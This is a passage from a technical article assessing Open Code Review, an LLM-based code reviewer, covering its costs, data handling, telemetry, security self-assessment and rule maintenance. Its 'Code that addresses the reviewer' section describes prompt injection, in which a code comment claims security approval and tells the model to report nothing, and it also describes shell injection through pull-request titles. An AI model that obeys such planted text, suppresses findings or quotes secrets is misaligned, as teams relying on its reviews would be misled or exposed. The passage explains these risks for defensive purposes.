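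The measured average may also be too low for current versions. By November, the program ran two review rounds by default, plus a planning step when a file had at least 50 changed lines. Neither appears in the August paper. The test's pull requests may also differ from the team's, and larger changes would probably use more tokens. The team would get a much better estimate by running the tool on a few dozen of its own recent pull requests.

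The `--max-tokens-budget` option sets a token budget for one run. Once a run exceeds its budget, the program starts no more groups of files, publishes the results it has and marks the remaining files as failed. The option makes costs more predictable, but large changes may get only a partial review.

The time programmers spend reading the comments could cost more than the tokens. At the August rate, 1,000 reviews a month with Claude-4.6-Opus would produce about 2,940 comments that match no listed problem. At two minutes each, checking them would take a programmer 98 hours.

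Hosted services need less set-up but aren't necessarily cheaper. Anthropic says in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* that its hosted reviewer costs more than lighter alternatives because it is designed for depth.

### Where does the code go?

Open Code Review runs on the team's own machine and sends code to the model provider the user configured. It sends the diffs, the rules and any other files the agent opens in the repository, so a file excluded from review may still be sent.

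Alibaba doesn't mention receiving a separate copy of the code, but it would receive the code if the team chose DashScope, Alibaba Cloud's model service and one of the built-in options. In delegation mode, the code goes to the coding agent's provider.

A team can keep its code on its own machines by running a model locally with software such as vLLM or Ollama. The model must support function calling and have a large enough context window. The August test didn't report results for small local models, so a team that needs this privacy should test its model first.

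The program also saves a record of each review session, including the messages to and from the model. These records contain parts of the code, so a team should protect and delete them as it would other copies of the code. GitHub discards its hosted machines after each job, but records on a laptop or a company server can remain.

The command `ocr viewer` displays the records in a browser. Users can replay a review, mark comments as fixed or ignored, and hide them. By default, only the computer running the viewer can access it.

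The viewer also checks the host name in each request to prevent DNS rebinding. In this attack, a malicious website points its own domain name at the visitor's computer, which can allow the site to read data from a program running there through the browser. The viewer rejects these requests because they still contain the website's domain name.

This check doesn't replace a password. A program other than a browser can put any host name in a request, including `localhost`, which the viewer always accepts. Anyone who opens the viewer to a network with `--addr :3000` should restrict access another way, such as with a firewall.

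Telemetry, which sends operating data such as timings to a monitoring system, is off by default. A user who turns it on chooses where the data goes. A separate setting, `telemetry.content_logging`, adds the prompts and the model's responses, including the code they contain.

These settings are in the user's home directory, so a pull request can't change them. Claude Code similarly ignores telemetry export settings in a repository's files, according to Anthropic's *Monitoring usage*, so those files can't turn on telemetry or set where it's sent.

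### Code that addresses the reviewer

The model reads the code under review as text, and the author of a pull request can put instructions in that text. A code comment might say that the security team has already approved the file and that the reviewer should report nothing. The model may follow such instructions, a problem known as prompt injection. Li and colleagues did not test the tool on pull requests designed to mislead it.

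Open Code Review's standard tools limit the damage because they can't run commands or change files. But a misled model could fail to report a real problem, or open a file that contains a password and quote the password in a comment. The risk is greater with a plug-in, because the coding agent reads the comments and may be able to edit files and run commands.

Some of the shell commands suggested in the GitHub example insert the pull request's title or branch name directly. The person who submits the pull request chooses both, so a carefully written title could make the machine run other commands. A team can prevent this by passing these values through environment variables and quoting them.

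The example's comment trigger checks a comment's text but not its author, so on a public repository a stranger could start reviews at the team's expense.

### What the self-assessment covers

According to Alibaba's OpenSSF self-assessment, last updated on 27 June 2026, the program's developers sign its releases so that users can check where a file came from. They also run automated tests and scan for known vulnerabilities in Go code on every proposed change. The tests execute 81.2% of the program's statements.

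Alibaba said in the assessment that it had received no vulnerability reports. The program had been public for less than six weeks at that point, so this is weak evidence that it is secure. Nobody seems to have published a security advisory since, but perhaps few outsiders have examined the code.

The assessment also contradicts the June README in several places:

- It says that keys come only from environment variables, but the README describes storing them in a configuration file.
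- It says that the program doesn't support unencrypted HTTP connections to a model, but the README gives an `http://` address for a local proxy.
- It names the npm package `opencodereview`, without Alibaba's prefix.

The errors may be harmless, but they show that the badge depends on the developers' own answers. A team with strict security requirements should check the points that matter to it. The assessment also doesn't cover the quality of the reviews.

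### Protecting and maintaining the rules

To stop a pull request from changing the rules for its own review, a team can take the rule file from the main branch:

```
git show origin/main:.opencodereview/rule.json > /tmp/rules.json
ocr review --rule /tmp/rules.json --from origin/main --to "$HEAD_SHA"
```

This works only if the file is complete, because the program otherwise falls back on the project's own rules and exclusions, which the pull request may have changed. A safer file ends with a rule for all paths and has its own list of exclusions:

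```json
{
  "rules": [
    {"path": "payments/**/*.java",
     "rule": "Amounts must be in cents.",
     "merge_system_rule": true},
    {"path": "**/*",
     "rule": "Report changes that could lose data.",
     "merge_system_rule": true}
  ],
  "exclude": ["vendor/**"]
}
```

The `merge_system_rule` setting makes the program keep Alibaba's built-in checklists alongside these rules. A team should require a second person's approval for changes to the rules and to the workflow that runs the review.

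A team has to keep its rules up to date. If it renames the `payments` folder, the first rule stops matching without an error, and the folder's files get only the general rule. `ocr rules check` can reveal this, but only if someone runs it. A team that copies the built-in text into its own rules will also miss any improvements Alibaba makes to that text.

Long rules cost money because the program resends them in every round. If a team adds 1,000 tokens to a rule that applies to five files per pull request, and each file takes ten rounds, 1,000 pull requests use 50 million more tokens. That is 13% of the 385 million in the cost example, although many of the added tokens may be cached.

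ByteDance found that deleting rules can help as much as adding them. A team could test a change to the rules by keeping a few old pull requests with known bugs and reviewing each several times. Li and colleagues suggest that future work could reduce this manual effort by deriving rules from past reviews.

### When a review finds nothing

A review without comments is weak evidence that the code is sound. In the August test, the tool found between 12% and 20% of the listed problems. Suppose half of a team's changes contain one problem each, and the tool has a 20% chance of finding it. If false alarms are equally likely on changes with and without a problem, a review without comments lowers the chance of a problem only from 50% to about 44% (0.4/(0.4 + 0.5)).

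A clean result would mean more if the tool is better at finding serious bugs than minor ones, but a team can't assume this.

The review may also have been incomplete. The program reports files it couldn't finish as warnings, which are easy to miss in an automated check. The GitHub example's message, "Looks good to me", doesn't mention them. Alibaba's instructions for coding agents include a better message, which gives the number of files reviewed and says that the tool found no critical, high or medium issues. A team could post a similar message on its pull requests, along with the total number of changed files and a list of those the tool skipped.
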